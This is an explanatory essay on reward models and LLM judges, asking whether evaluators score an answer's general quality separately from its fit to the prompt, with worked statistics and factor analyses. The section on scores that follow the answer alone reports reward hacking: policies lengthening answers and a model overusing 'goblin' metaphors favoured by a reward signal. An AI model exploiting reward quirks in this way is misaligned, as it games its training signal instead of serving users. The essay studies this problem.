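# Is appropriateness a separate dimension from valence in learned preference judgments?

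## What it means for an answer to be good, and good for its question

To tell better answers from worse ones, developers of language models have human raters or other models score the responses to questions and instructions. They use these scores to compare models and to train new ones. A score can reflect two things that are easily confused: how good the answer is in itself and how well it fits the question. A fluent, correct, polite paragraph about how vaccines work deserves a high score as an answer to "How do vaccines work?" but is useless as a response to "Write a function that sorts a list of numbers."

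Valence is how good an evaluator judges an answer to be, regardless of the question that came with it. Appropriateness is how well the answer suits its prompt, meaning the particular question or instruction it responds to. Moving the vaccine paragraph from one prompt to the other doesn't change its valence, but lowers its appropriateness from high to nearly zero. Conversely, a working sorting function with cryptic variable names and no comments is low in valence but a decent reply to the sorting request.

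The distinction between a good answer and a good answer to its question is not always clear, because correctness can depend on the answer alone or also on the question. A statement about antibodies is true or false under any prompt, while the one-word answer "Paris" is right for some questions and wrong for others, and can hardly be called good or bad on its own.

Researchers who evaluate text-generating systems have drawn much the same distinction under other names. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form for recording how an experiment with human raters worked, including whether the raters judged an output "in its own right" or relative to the input. For example, raters can judge how poetic a text is from the text alone, but they need the input passage to judge whether it contains the answer to a generated question. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The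 QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, build the same distinction into a catalogue of 111 quality criteria. One of their worked examples shows that asking raters about valence does not guarantee that the ratings measure only valence. Novikova and colleagues showed raters input data next to two generated sentences and asked whether a native speaker could have produced each sentence. Belz and colleagues classify this as quality in its own right because the question doesn't refer to the input, but they add that seeing the input may have affected the ratings anyway.

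The definitions of valence and appropriateness here are working ones, and "appropriate" is the easier to misread because other writers use it differently. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use it for what a community accepts in conduct, dress and speech, so that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently. Belz and colleagues mostly use it for fit to a situation or audience, as when raters decide which of two news summaries is more suitable for a child. One of their criteria, whether a system's reply is the right type of response to its input, is closer to the sense used here. Elsewhere the word often just means safe. The vaccine paragraph is a socially acceptable and safe reply to the sorting request, but it is the wrong answer.

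### Three kinds of evaluator

Human raters are the oldest kind and supply much of the data that the others depend on. They are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use their scores to build something faster.

Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to turn a prompt and an answer into one number. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, which starts from an ordinary language model. The language model takes the prompt and answer as a single stretch of text and turns them into a long list of numbers (its internal representation). A small extra layer, often just a weighted sum, converts that list into the score. This design doesn't set the prompt apart as the standard for judging the answer, so the model can only learn to treat it that way in training.

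A language-model judge is a general language model that works from written instructions, roughly "here is a question and an answer, rate the answer from 1 to 10". It may not check for relevance even when the instructions tell it to. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen small models (8 billion parameters or fewer) as judges on a test of picking the high-quality, on-topic answer out of four. Guessing gives 25%. The judges averaged between 19.5% and 27.3%, depending on whether they rated answers one at a time, compared them in pairs or ranked all four together. Some of this is probably difficulty with the format, since one 1-billion-parameter model scored 2.1% in pairs. But the same models averaged 59.6% when each read only the answer and guessed the prompt behind it, with the answer scored by the word overlap between the guess and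 the real prompt. The vaccine paragraph would fail this test as a reply to the sorting request, however well written it was, because no reader would guess that request from it. The small models evidently had enough information to notice a mismatch but made little use of it as judges.

### Ratings and choices

Evaluators judge answers in two main formats. In a rating, the evaluator scores one answer on a scale, say 0 to 4 for helpfulness. In a pairwise choice, the evaluator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Reward models can learn from either. With ratings, training pushes the model's score towards the human score. Choices don't provide a target score, so developers need a rule that links the model's scores to choices.

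The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which its inventors published in 1952 and which statisticians used for ranking competitors such as sports teams. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ under prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

The difference in the exponent is the reward gap. If the vaccine paragraph scores 3 under the vaccine question and a rival answer scores 2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible, which in practice widens the gap in favour of the answer they chose.

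*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the formula's assumptions about raters. The formula assumes that every answer has one fixed value under its prompt, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the larger total. It also assumes that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The formula therefore treats disagreement among raters as noise around a single scale. If half the raters reward polish and the other half reward fit to the question, the formula cannot represent that difference and still returns one number per answer.

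Preference datasets also have far fewer comparisons per item than sport does. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. An answer in a typical preference dataset is compared only once, with one other answer. The reward model therefore has to score it from features it shares with other answers, and general polish is an obvious candidate.

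The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so raising both by the same amount for a given prompt changes no predicted choice (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Pairwise choices therefore can't show whether a mediocre answer to one prompt beats a good answer to another. Ratings carry some of that information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained matched reward models on groups of four rated answers per prompt. One version had to reproduce each prompt's average rating, and another had to reproduce only the differences within the group. The differences-only version ordered answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%, for the larger model size). But when each version picked the best 30% of answers from the whole pool, the differences-only version's picks averaged 0.118 points lower than the other's on the 0-to-4 scale.

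*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both helpfulness ratings and preferences for the same pairs of answers. The strength of people's preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, the raters consistently preferred one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences pick up finer differences than a five-point scale can.

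The 45.5% figure for human raters may reflect real fine distinctions, surface appeal or a mixture, and the choices alone don't show which. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how surface appeal affects language-model judges. After a judge had preferred one of two answers, the losing answer was rewritten to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, and the pair was judged again. The preference flipped about 35% of the time when the judge compared the answers directly, and 9% of the time when it rated them separately. In a companion test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the judges were told to assess only that. Separate ratings were equal in 85% to 93% of cases, but the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The judges were older open models, so the exact rates may not carry over to others. Still,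 when two answers are about equally appropriate, a forced choice must depend on some other difference, which could be surface appeal.

### What "separate" could mean

The claim that valence and appropriateness are separate can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one can leave the others unsettled.

The claim may be about data, meaning that the two qualities vary independently across many answers. To test this, a researcher would collect ratings of general quality and of fit for perhaps a thousand answers and see whether one rating predicts the other. The standard tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ratings. The result depends on the sample as much as on the evaluator. Current models rarely give answers that are wholly off the point, such as a paragraph about vaccines in reply to a coding request. If the weak answers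 in a sample come from weak models, they will tend to be both badly written and off the point, and the two ratings will be correlated even for a rater who can tell the qualities apart. A rater who marks everything harshly will also produce a correlation, as will one whose liking for the prose affects the mark for relevance.

Or the claim may be about storage, meaning that a model represents the two qualities in different parts of its internal state. Some reward models look as if they settle this by construction. Wang and colleagues, for their work on ratings and preferences, trained one that reads five scores off a single internal representation, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each with its own set of weights. Five outputs need not mean five stored qualities, though. If the five sets of weights are nearly proportional to one another, the model has one quality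 under five names. Evidence of separate storage would be a component of the representation that follows fit and ignores polish, along with another that does the reverse. The final score cannot supply this evidence, since a model could store both qualities and then add them into one number. (That additive picture of a score has complications of its own.)

The remaining claim is that we can change either quality while holding the other fixed, and the score will respond. We can swap the prompt and keep the vaccine paragraph, or garble the paragraph's grammar and keep the prompt, and any change in the score must come from whichever one we changed. An evaluator could show a near-perfect correlation between the two qualities on ordinary data and still respond correctly to both changes.

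If an evaluator tracks appropriateness, its score for an answer must depend on the prompt, but an intervention that changes only the prompt can also change the score for other reasons. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a widely used reward model scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions, a difference that is hard to defend as a judgment of fit. The same experiment also found that answers received a bonus when scored under the prompt that had produced them, which looks much more like appropriateness.

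### What goes wrong when scores follow the answer alone

This distinction matters in training, where developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model (the policy) so that its answers get higher scores from a reward model or judge. If much of the score depends on the answer alone, the policy can raise its score by acquiring traits that score well under every prompt, without answering any particular question better.

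Mao and colleagues point out that almost no pair of answers appears twice in a preference dataset. A reward model can therefore learn to widen the reward gap within each pair using only the answers, and its training error will still fall. They took a reward model that does well on standard benchmarks and replaced the prompts with others from the same datasets. The reward gaps still centred on their original values.

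Length is the familiar example of what a policy then learns. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites work in which models trained on human feedback raised their rewards by making answers longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger case. The company had trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, the signal gave answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other answers to the same problem. A goblin metaphor may suit a user who has asked for a playful, nerdy assistant, so the higher scores were not simply a mistake. But the signal favored the words across all sorts of problems, and creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had not applied, as with it. GPT-5.5 never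 launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor had, and OpenAI eventually added an instruction against them to its coding tool.

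## What scores can and cannot separate

OpenAI's staff could measure the goblin bonus because they knew which words to look for. Most traits that raise a score under every prompt are harder to name, so researchers who want to know how much of a score depends on the answer alone split up the score instead. The simplest way is to treat it as a sum of parts.

### A score as a sum

Suppose rater $k$ scores answer $j$ as a reply to prompt $i$. We can write the score as

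$$X_{ijk} = \mu + p_i + a_j + m_{ij} + c_k + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores. The prompt effect $p_i$ is positive if answers to prompt $i$ tend to score high, perhaps because the question is easy. The answer effect $a_j$ is positive if answer $j$ tends to score high whatever the prompt. The match effect $m_{ij}$ is how much answer $j$ gains or loses from being paired with prompt $i$. The rater effect $c_k$ is positive if rater $k$ is lenient, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise. In this model the answer effect is valence and the match effect is appropriateness.

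Sums like this come from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963 to work out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people taking the test and how much from raters, tasks and occasions. To tell the terms apart, we need a crossed table, in which every answer appears under every prompt. Here is a small one, leaving out raters and noise:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Prompt mean |
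|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer mean | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Answer A averages one point above the overall mean of 3.5 and answer B one point below it, so the answer effects are +1 and −1. The prompt effects are +0.5 and −0.5. From these we would predict a score of 3.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 5 for answer A under prompt 1. The actual score is 6, so the match effect there is +1. The same subtraction gives −1 for A under prompt 2, −1 for B under prompt 1 and +1 for B under prompt 2. (The arithmetic is standard: *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* sets it out for people, questionnaire items and countries.)

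Under prompt 1, answer A scores four points higher than answer B, with two points from valence and two from appropriateness. Under prompt 2, A still leads by two points on valence, but B is more appropriate by two points, so they tie.

The match effect leaves out part of what people ordinarily call appropriateness. A reply such as "Could you tell me more about what you need?" suits many prompts moderately well. This general suitability is part of the answer effect in the sum, because it raises the reply's average score across prompts.

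### What ordinary data leave out

Ordinary datasets don't contain the whole table. Someone writes or generates an answer to one prompt, and raters score it under that prompt. Few developers would pay a rater to grade a paragraph about vaccines as a sorting function. If A is an answer to prompt 1 and B an answer to prompt 2, the dataset holds a 6 and a 3 and nothing else. Very different evaluators could have produced those two scores:

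| Evaluator | A under 1 | B under 2 | A under 2 (not in data) | B under 1 (not in data) | Size of answer effect | Size of match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the table above | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks only at the answer | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Looks only at the prompt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 0 to any mismatch | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

These evaluators all produce the same dataset, but they differ in whether valence and appropriateness affect the scores at all. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because each new answer adds one score and two unknowns, its answer effect and its match effect.

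The evaluator that gives 0 to any mismatch also shows why a crossed table needs many prompts. It gives A credit only for how well A answers prompt 1, yet A's calculated answer effect is +0.75, because prompt 1 makes up half of A's average when there are only two prompts. With a hundred prompts, and each answer mismatched to 99 of them, A would average 0.06 and B 0.03, and the spurious effect would nearly disappear.

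Preference datasets usually have at least two answers per prompt, so we can see whether one prompt's answers score higher than another's and how much two answers to the same prompt differ. We still can't tell whether that difference is in valence or appropriateness. HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers, has 10,160 training prompts with two answers each, by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's count. A table pairing every prompt with every answer would have more than 200 million cells, and the dataset fills 20,320 of them.

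Statisticians call such a design nested, and it causes the same problem when people grade students. In *Measuring medical students’ professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, tutors were nested within occasions, so the analysis could estimate how students' scores shifted between occasions but not between tutors.

The problem is easy to miss when every answer responds to the same prompt. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies generalizability theory to language-model judges, using simulated scores for 120 language learners who each wrote to a professor asking for more time. Differences between the answers account for 67.5% of the variation in scores, which looks like a strong signal. But with only one task, a well-written request and a request that suits the situation raise the same term, and the ratings cannot separate them. (Kishore's "prompts" are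 different wordings of the judge's instructions, not different questions.)

A trained reward model is easier to study than its training data because a researcher can easily fill in an empty cell of the table by giving the model answer A with prompt 2 and recording the score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filled in part of the table this way, the match between an answer and its own prompt was the largest term, 4 to 18 times the size of the answer effect.

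### What pairwise choices leave undetermined

Even when the table is full, training on pairwise choices can't determine any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. If we add 10 to both scores under prompt 2, A and B each score 13 and still tie. In the crossed table, such a shift changes the overall mean and the prompt effects but not the answer or match effects.

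*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, calls this a "well-known under-specification issue" and uses it. The method rewrites the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. One term in the rewritten formula takes a lot of computation to estimate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of every comparison. The paper also notes that adding $c(x)$ to the reward doesn't change the best policy, provided that training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The constant therefore doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt.

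The shift does matter for the seemingly obvious test of appropriateness, which is to score an answer under its own prompt and then under another to see whether the score falls. A's score falls from 6 to 3 in the original table but rises from 6 to 13 in the shifted version, although both versions produce the same choices. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the shift changes any such comparison by the difference between the two prompts' constants. Comparing reward gaps avoids this, since A's lead is 4 under prompt 1 and 0 under prompt 2 in both versions.

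Training on ratings does determine the constant, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show. Suppose that raters gave both answers a 3 under prompt 2 and the model gives both a 13. For a group of answers to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

where $r_j$ is the model's score, $h_j$ the human rating, $e_j$ the difference between them, and a bar means an average over the group. The first part on the right asks whether the model has the differences within the group right. In the example it is zero, because the model is wrong by 10 on both answers. The second part compares the two averages and comes to 100, so training pulls the scores down towards 3. The matched reward models described earlier, which did or did not have to reproduce each prompt's average rating, differed in exactly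 this second part. A further version had to reproduce averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts. When it picked the best 30% of answers from the whole pool, its picks were 0.111 points worse on the 0-to-4 scale than those of the version with the correct averages. So having some target for the average was not enough.

Reward models trained on ratings can still have prompt effects that human ratings lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts on HelpSteer2's validation set. The share was about zero for the human ratings, 34% to 57% for three public reward models trained on ratings, and 45% to 64% for three trained on choices. The models had different training data, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, but it suggests that training on ratings doesn't guarantee sensible prompt effects on new prompts. Another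 option, which Sun and colleagues analyse, is to ask raters to compare answers to different prompts. This would fix the constants of different prompts relative to each other, though raters may find it odd to choose between a good recipe and a good proof.

Neither ratings nor choices distinguish a considered preference from a habit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition under which a set of choices fits Bradley–Terry scores. In this model, the log odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the reward gap between the two, so they must add up to zero around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. For example, if the log odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. A steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats meets this condition, yet it can reverse the order that raters would have settled on after careful thought.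 A reward model that fits the choices well may therefore have fitted the bias well too.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues, who found that reward gaps hardly moved on average when the prompts were replaced, also worked out a way to measure the part that doesn't depend on the prompt. They assume that a score is the sum of a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. The reward gap between two answers splits in the same way. Write $g(x)$ for the gap under prompt $x$, $f$ for its prompt-free part and $s(x)$ for its prompt-related part:

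$$g(x) = f + s(x)$$

In the slides for the paper, Mao and colleagues explain $f$ as the reward model's preference between responses when the prompt is unknown. The prompt-related part is the extra information about the preference gained from knowing the prompt.

Infinitely many splits satisfy this equation, since we can move any amount from $f$ to $s(x)$. Mao and colleagues narrow them down with conditions on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity tells you about another and is zero when the two are independent. They imagine drawing a prompt and a pair of answers from the dataset and then making a random choice between the answers in each of four ways:

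- The full choice uses the whole gap $g(x)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The averaged choice uses the probability of the full choice, averaged over the prompts that the pair could have come from.
- The prompt-related choice uses only $s(x)$.
- The prompt-free choice uses only $f$.

Mao and colleagues' first condition is that the prompt-related choice has zero mutual information with the averaged choice. If $s(x)$ holds only what the prompt adds, it should not help predict which answer the model scores higher on average. Their second condition is that the prompt-free choice has as much mutual information with the averaged choice as with the full one. Averaging over prompts discards information about the prompt, so if the prompt-free choice contains no such information, the mutual information should not fall. They prove that this second condition always holds when the prompt-free score depends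 only on the answer.

The conditions have a useless solution in which $s(x)$ is plus infinity for every pair and $f$ is minus infinity. The prompt-related choice then always goes to the first answer and the prompt-free choice always to the second. A choice that never varies has no mutual information with anything, so both conditions hold, but we learn nothing about the reward model from the split. To exclude this solution, Mao and colleagues also require the prompt-related choice to have the highest possible entropy overall, which with two options means a 50–50 split between the first and second answers.

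One way to satisfy all of this is to balance each pair separately. Writing $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt-free gap is the number $f$ for which

$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(g(x) - f\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Once we subtract $f$, each answer should win half the time on average across prompts. Balancing every pair is sufficient for this but not necessary. Some pairs could lean towards the first answer and others towards the second, as long as these imbalances cancel out and are unrelated to the averaged choice.

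Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 under one prompt and 0 under two others, all equally weighted. An ordinary mean would give a prompt-free gap of 1. But with $f = 1$ the three probabilities are 0.88, 0.27 and 0.27, which average 0.47 instead of 0.5, so 1 is too high. Because the average always falls as $f$ rises, a binary search finds the answer quickly. If scores run from 0 to 4, $f$ must lie between −4 and 4. The midpoint, 0, gives an average of 0.65, so $f$ must be higher. Trying 2 gives 0.32, 1 gives 0.47 and 0.5 gives 0.56, so $f$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the search converges on about 0.84. The result is below the mean because the formula flattens out at large gaps. Moving from a gap of 0 to 3 raises the probability by 0.45, and another 3 points would add less than 0.05.

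#### Which prompts count

So far the three prompts have had equal weight. Mao and colleagues want to weight each prompt by the probability that it led to this pair of answers. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to how common the prompt is, multiplied by the probability that someone given the prompt would produce both answers. If a language model wrote the answers and its parameters are available, we can compute the probability of the answers given the prompt by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word or word fragment. For other datasets, they approximate the weights by giving the real prompt a fixed weight and dividing the rest equally among a sample of other prompts.

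The prompt-free gap depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the gap of 3 belongs to the real prompt and the zeros to the other two. If the real prompt's weight rises from one third to one half, the prompt-free gap rises from 0.84 to 1.5. At a weight of 0.9 it is 2.8, and at 1 it is the full 3, since there is no other prompt to compare with. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this last case, calling it a pessimistic estimate because it treats a preference as prompt-free until other prompts show otherwise. But exact weighting could often come close to it. A language model would almost never write a paragraph about vaccines in reply to a request for a sorting function, so the sorting request would get almost no weight, and nearly the whole gap between two vaccine paragraphs would count as prompt-free. A large prompt-free gap may then mean only that the answers are specific to their question.

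Working with gaps has another limitation. Imagine that two answers about vaccines score 8 and 6 under the vaccine question and 2 and 0 under the sorting request. Both lose 6 points under the sorting request because neither sorts a list. But the gap is 2 under both prompts, so the method counts all of it as prompt-free. Subtracting one score from the other removes any penalty for mismatch that the two answers share, along with the arbitrary constant $c(x)$. A reward model could therefore mark down irrelevant answers heavily, as the crossed results of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski indicate, and still keep much the same gaps when someone replaces the prompt.

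#### Why not take a plain average?

The crossed table averages an answer's score over prompts and treats the result as its prompt-free score. Mao and colleagues reject this simpler method because a rare extreme score can dominate the average. In their example, answer A scores a million and answer B scores 0 under one prompt in a thousand. Under all the others, A scores 0 and B scores 1. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, so A looks far better, although B scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. The balance condition puts B ahead by about one point.

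They attribute the failure to the free constant, arguing that scores under different prompts can have different scales and so shouldn't be added together. That is a good reason when the two answers come from different sets of prompts. In their own example, however, both answers have the same prompts with the same weights, so any constant would cancel when we subtract one average from the other. The problem there is that a single enormous gap outweighs 999 small ones. Whether it should is debatable, since we might well want the million to count if it reflected a real difference in value. The balance condition limits the influence of any one prompt, much as a median does. With two equally weighted prompts, the two methods give the same result, which for the crossed table is a prompt-free gap of 2.

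One advantage of the averages is that they are consistent across pairs. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the same three equally weighted prompts. If A leads B by 3, 0 and 0, and B leads C by 0, 3 and 0, then A leads C by 3, 3 and 0. The balance condition gives prompt-free gaps of 0.84 for A over B, 0.84 for B over C and 2.16 for A over C. The first two add up to 1.68, not 2.16, so no set of prompt-free scores for A, B and C could produce all three gaps. The mean gaps of 1, 1 and 2 do add up. The balance condition can therefore measure how much of a particular gap is prompt-free, but it won't always yield a valence score for each answer.

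#### When the parts don't add

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the main limitation of their work. Because it may not suit every reward model or dataset, they don't use the prompt-related part directly as a score. They also test a case in which the parts multiply. The prompt-free factor is the answer's length divided by the average length, and the prompt-related factor is 1 if the answer is the better one for the prompt and 0.1 if it is the worse one. Doubling the length of an average-length answer then raises its score from 1 to 2 if it is the better answer, but only from 0.1 to 0.2 if it is the worse one, so length doesn't add a fixed amount. When they applied their method to simulated scores of this kind, it still gave smaller prompt-free gaps to most of the pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. That is enough for their use in training, where they postpone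 examples with large prompt-free gaps, but not for reading the gaps as exact quantities.

Taking logarithms makes the multiplied scores additive, since doubling the length then adds the same amount everywhere. So whether polish and fit contribute separately to a score, or each makes the other count for more, depends partly on the scale. An interaction found on a five-point scale could disappear on another scale even if the evaluator still ranks the answers to a prompt the same way.

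### Is the prompt-free part a mistake?

Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free part as the "overall evaluation" of a response. But when they discuss training, they treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of "strong prejudice" and say that an ideal reward model's preferences depend solely on prompt-related information. The definition doesn't justify this harsher description. Calling a preference a prejudice because it ignores the prompt is a judgment about how the evaluator ought to work, which doesn't follow from a description of how it works.

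Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model), build the harsher judgment into a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The prompt and the two answers influence a contextual signal $S$, which is how much better one answer meets the prompt's need. The answers alone influence $A$, the "context-free artifact", such as length, bold type, bullet points or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:". The label recording which answer was preferred depends on $S$ and possibly on $A$. Liu and colleagues argue that a good reward model should have no arrow from $A$ to the label.

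They also prove that ordinary training data can't always show whether the arrow is there. Suppose the answer that fits the prompt better is always longer, by an amount exactly proportional to how much better it fits. A rule that rewards only fit and a rule that also rewards length can then predict identical labels. The half-empty table has the same problem, because when answers appear only under their own prompts, the effects of length and fit can't be separated unless the two happen to vary separately within the pairs.

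To remove the arrow, Liu and colleagues create new examples by moving answers between prompts. They label an answer written for the prompt as better than one written for a different prompt, and they label the pair a tie if neither answer was written for the prompt. The tie rule assumes that when both answers are irrelevant, no other difference between them should count. That seems right if one answer uses bullet points and the other is plain text. But suppose the prompt asks for a sorting function, and the answers are an accurate paragraph about vaccines and one claiming that vaccines contain tracking chips. A tie is defensible as a judgment of usefulness, since neither answer helps the person who asked, but many people would still rather the assistant gave the true one.

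Truthfulness and clarity are the obvious candidates for qualities that belong in the prompt-free part. They help under most prompts, and an evaluator that gave them no general credit would make strange choices. There are exceptions, since someone writing a quiz may need a plausible false answer, and a teacher may want a badly written paragraph for students to correct. But for the prompt-free gap between the vaccine paragraph and a garbled copy of it to be zero, the garbled copy would have to do as well as the original across the prompts that count, and hardly any real prompt calls for a garbled answer. We would want a gap near zero between the vaccine paragraph and a competent sorting function, however, because each is the better answer to a different question.

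Liu and colleagues could reply that truthfulness already counts in their graph, through $S$. A true answer usually meets the need of the prompt better than a false one, so a reward model can learn to favour it for that reason, and $A$ contains only what is left over. This reading is reasonable and makes the tie rule less drastic, but "depends only on the answers" is then not enough to identify the artifacts. The accuracy of a claim about antibodies depends only on the answer, just as the answer's length does. They differ because accuracy nearly always helps the person asking, while extra length sometimes helps and sometimes wastes their time. To sort good prompt-free preferences from bad ones, we have to know what people need from answers, and the structure of the scores doesn't contain that information.

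In terms of the sum, the evaluator's error is the difference between its answer effect and the answer effect of the quality we want to measure. Kishore's simulation shows how one might look for this error. The simulated judges agreed with one another and with the simulated human raters well enough to pass the usual checks, but length correlated at 0.56 with the judges' scores and only 0.38 with the human scores. The correlation with human scores need not be a bias, because the explanations and apologies that make a request to a professor more appropriate also make it longer. The judges' additional preference for length was a bias, which Kishore had built into the simulation. For each standard deviation of extra length (about ten words), the judges gave 0.23 points more than the humans did, on a scale from 0 to 5. With real ratings, the bias isn't known in advance. If human raters also favor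 long answers too much, comparing a judge with them will make the shared part of the bias look like quality.

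## Factor analyses of scores and of reward-model features

All the splits so far need scores for the same answer under several prompts, and few datasets have them. But many datasets have several ratings of each answer, such as one for correctness and one for style, and researchers often run factor analyses on these ratings. If evaluators judge valence and appropriateness separately, the two might appear as separate factors.

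### From correlations to factors

Suppose raters score a large set of answers for clarity, accuracy and detail. Clarity correlates at 0.72 with accuracy and 0.63 with detail, and accuracy correlates at 0.56 with detail. All three ratings may partly reflect a single hidden variable, or factor. A criterion's loading is the strength of its link to the factor, and the correlation between two criteria is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for clarity, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.7 for detail fit all three correlations, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

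With several uncorrelated factors, we add up the products. Writing $\lambda_{cf}$ for the loading of criterion $c$ on factor $f$, the correlation between criteria $c$ and $d$ is

$$r_{cd} = \sum_f \lambda_{cf}\,\lambda_{df}$$

The squared loadings of one criterion add up to its communality, which is the share of its variance that the factors account for. In the example, clarity has a communality of 0.81. The other 19% of its variance is either noise or something that only the clarity ratings measure, and factor analysis can't separate the two.

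The analyst has to choose how many factors to keep, usually by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much variance lies along a direction in the data, in units of one criterion's variance. The usual rule is to keep factors with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor accounting for less variance than a single criterion summarises nothing.

The analyst also has to choose a rotation. With two or more factors, infinitely many sets of loadings give the same correlations, just as you can turn the grid on a map without moving the towns. Most analysts pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The most popular method, varimax, makes the squared loadings within each factor as uneven as possible, so that each factor has a few large loadings and many small ones.

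### Five criteria and one judge

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, published a factor analysis small enough to check by hand. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from an early version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4o, rated answers on five criteria, from "much better" to "much worse" than the baseline, and they converted 12,000 of these judgments into scores from 1 to 5. They kept factors with an eigenvalue above 0.75, a looser cut-off than usual, and applied varimax rotation, which gave three factors they named Quality, Accuracy and Brevity.

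| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 | 0.928 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 | 0.866 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 | 0.369 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 | 0.041 |
| Share of all variance | 40.6% | 12.0% | 11.4% | |

The communality of correctness is 0.809² + 0.574² + 0.103² ≈ 0.6545 + 0.3295 + 0.0106 ≈ 0.995. For safety, it is 0.0094 + 0.0320 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.042, which differs from the published 0.041 only by rounding. The squared loadings in the Quality column sum to about 2.03, so Quality accounts for about 41% of the five criteria's total variance of 5.

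Correctness, completeness and style load almost equally on Quality. Multiplying the loadings gives correlations of 0.85 between correctness and completeness, 0.81 between correctness and style, and 0.90 between completeness and style. Although the judge had instructions not to mix criteria, with the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness, an answer that won on one of the three usually won on the others.

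Safety stands almost outside the three factors, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.18 with the main group. Feuer and colleagues call this troubling and take it to mean that safety measures something almost entirely independent. A duller explanation is that two answers to a typical Arena-Hard question seldom differ in safety. If most safety verdicts are ties and the rest are fairly arbitrary, the correlations will be low whatever the judge understands about safety. (Datasets with a separate safety label offer a better test.)

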